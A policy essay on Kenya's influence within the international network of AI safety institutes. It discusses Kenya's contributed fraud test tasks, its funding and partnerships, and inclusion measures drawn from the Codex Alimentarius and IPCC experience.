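Kenya's Cabinet has at least given AI more attention. On 30 June it set up a standing committee to coordinate AI policy across government, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

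An adviser at the British High Commission says in *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy* that Britain is financing the work and offering expertise where needed. Yet the *Call for Comments* (2026) from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy lists greater "strategic autonomy" among the policy's aims. Britain also coordinates the Network, and Kenya is its only African member. Kenya may therefore find it awkward to oppose Britain inside the Network, though the funding is not evidence of interference.

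Kenya has kept forming new partnerships. In September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*), but the two sides announced no money, computing power or timetable. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reports that Kenya was also working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration about AI safety. One focus of the African effort is protecting children. These partnerships give Kenya more contacts but do not pay for a testing team.

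### Kenya's mark on the Network's work

The clearest sign of Kenya's influence is the set of ten fraud tasks it wrote for the third joint testing exercise. Seah and colleagues took the other tasks from published datasets, so Kenya was the only member to write a new set. Its tasks made up about an eighth of the fraud tests, and the other members used them too. Kenya therefore shaped part of the outcome without having an institute.

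Kenya has not led any of the three joint exercises. Britain and Singapore helped to lead all of them, and the United States and Japan helped to lead one each. Canada, France, South Korea, Australia and the EU have not led one either, so the exclusion of poorer countries by richer ones does not fully explain Kenya's position. Singapore has about six million people, far fewer than Kenya, but it has a funded institute whose staff can run the tests and analyse the results for everyone.

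Other members have led in other ways. Australia and Canada jointly led a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission. Kenya's influence on the Network's decisions is harder to judge because the announcements of the Network's new name and of Britain's role as coordinator do not record what each member argued for.

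Kenya has had more visible influence in another forum, the UN Environment Assembly, to which all UN members belong. In December 2025 it hosted the assembly in Nairobi and proposed the first UN resolution on AI's environmental effects. It did not need a testing laboratory to make its case. Governments adopted the resolution, and the UN Environment Programme must now report on matters such as AI's use of energy, water and minerals.

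Opoku concludes from this record that other African countries lack coordination rather than resources, and should appoint envoys and seek seats of their own. Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership but thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported models and contribute benchmarks. Both are partly right. An active envoy probably got Kenya into the Network, but Opoku's evidence is mostly appointments, awards and memberships, which show presence and recognition rather than influence. The ten fraud tasks are better evidence of influence, and producing them required people who could write tests. Orembo proposes pooling such people in a regional institute under the African Union.

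### From inclusion to measurement

Inclusion was one of the Network's four founding priorities. Members promised to share information and technical tools "in accessible ways" with regions at all stages of development, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The aim was to let more people take part in the science of AI safety.

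By February 2026 the American description of the Network had changed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the Network as strengthening the science of evaluation and does not mention inclusion. The American institute's stated reason for taking part is to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is one member's press release, so it does not show that the others have abandoned the pledge. Stronger evidence that inclusion has not been a priority is that the Network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its founding.

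A focus on measurement does not have to hurt poorer members. The Network still publishes guidance that anyone can use for free, and a small country with good data has a fair chance of winning a technical argument. The joint exercises needed Kenya's Swahili speakers and its knowledge of local fraud. The danger is that the Network will measure only what is easy to score. A benchmark can record whether a model refuses to write a scam message, but it could not easily show whether a woman can appeal when an automated system cuts off her benefits.

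### What helped in food standards and climate science

Okolo and Raji propose several remedies, including travel money, rotating leadership and regular measurement of who takes part. Older international bodies have tried similar measures.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, sets international food standards. Trade rules use those standards as a reference, so food exporters have a strong reason to care about them. Between 2003 and 2015, a trust fund paid for more than 2,000 people from poorer countries to attend Codex meetings. Attendance can decide a close vote. In 2012, the commission set limits for ractopamine, a growth drug for livestock, by 69 votes to 67 with seven abstentions. About 40 of its more than 180 members did not vote, so a few more delegations could have reversed the result.

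Delegates also need evidence, so the trust fund helped Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan collect data on poisons from mould in sorghum, an important local grain that the international data covered poorly. The fund's successor, which began in 2016, gives countries grants over several years to build their own capacity, apparently because Codex had learned that paying for travel was not enough.

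AI institutes could apply the same lesson cheaply. If a trip costs $4,000, sending two people to three meetings a year costs $24,000. Paying two testers to write new test questions for three months would cost $30,000 at the smallest institute's salary of $60,000 a year. A donor who can fund only one should usually choose the questions, because they might change what all the other institutes test, while the trips would only ensure that the country attends. This holds as long as the Network agrees in advance to consider the questions.

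The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers regional balance when choosing who writes its reports. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected leaders choose among them. Experts from developing countries and former communist economies made up 37% of those they chose for the fifth assessment, 44% for the sixth and 51% for the seventh, which the IPCC is now preparing. Each of its three main working groups also has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

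Recruiting IPCC authors from more countries does not always bring in different views. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced the careers of authors in the fifth assessment and found that many had trained at American and British institutions and that a small number regularly wrote papers together. An AI tester from Freetown who trained entirely in London might likewise bring London's priorities to a meeting. IPCC authors also have to assess published research, so a region with few studies gets less attention however many authors it sends.

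Countries holding a rotating chair have sometimes influenced more than the agenda. India chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023, when the group admitted the African Union as a permanent member. But a chair cannot make powerful members cooperate, and the United States boycotted the G20 summit that South Africa hosted in November 2025. In the Network, a rotating chair would help a country only if it had enough staff to do the work.

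Reserved regional seats guarantee presence, and they work best when the holder has to consult its neighbours. The African Union can speak for 55 countries in the G20. Kenya has no mandate to speak for other African countries in the Network, so Sierra Leone has no formal way to put its concerns about Krio on the agenda through Kenya.

Observer status is cheap and lets a country see early what others are planning, but it gives the least power. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, although none of them belongs to the Council. Okolo and Raji found that none of the five was among the sixteen countries that had signed it by July 2025. Their absence may only reflect slow procedures at home, but it is a reason not to assume that countries will adopt rules because they helped to negotiate them.

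Shared authorship has the best record inside the Network because it produced the Kenyan fraud tasks. Members could build on this by pairing a first-time lead with an experienced institute in each joint exercise. For example, Kenya might lead the next test of fraud by AI agents with Singapore. The first such exercise would probably take longer, and Kenya would need money for staff.

With each paper, the Network could also publish a short record of who proposed the topic, who drafted each part and which comments changed the text. Okolo and Raji want clear measures of inclusion, and this one would cost almost nothing. It would also let outsiders see whether Kenya's proposals had changed anything.
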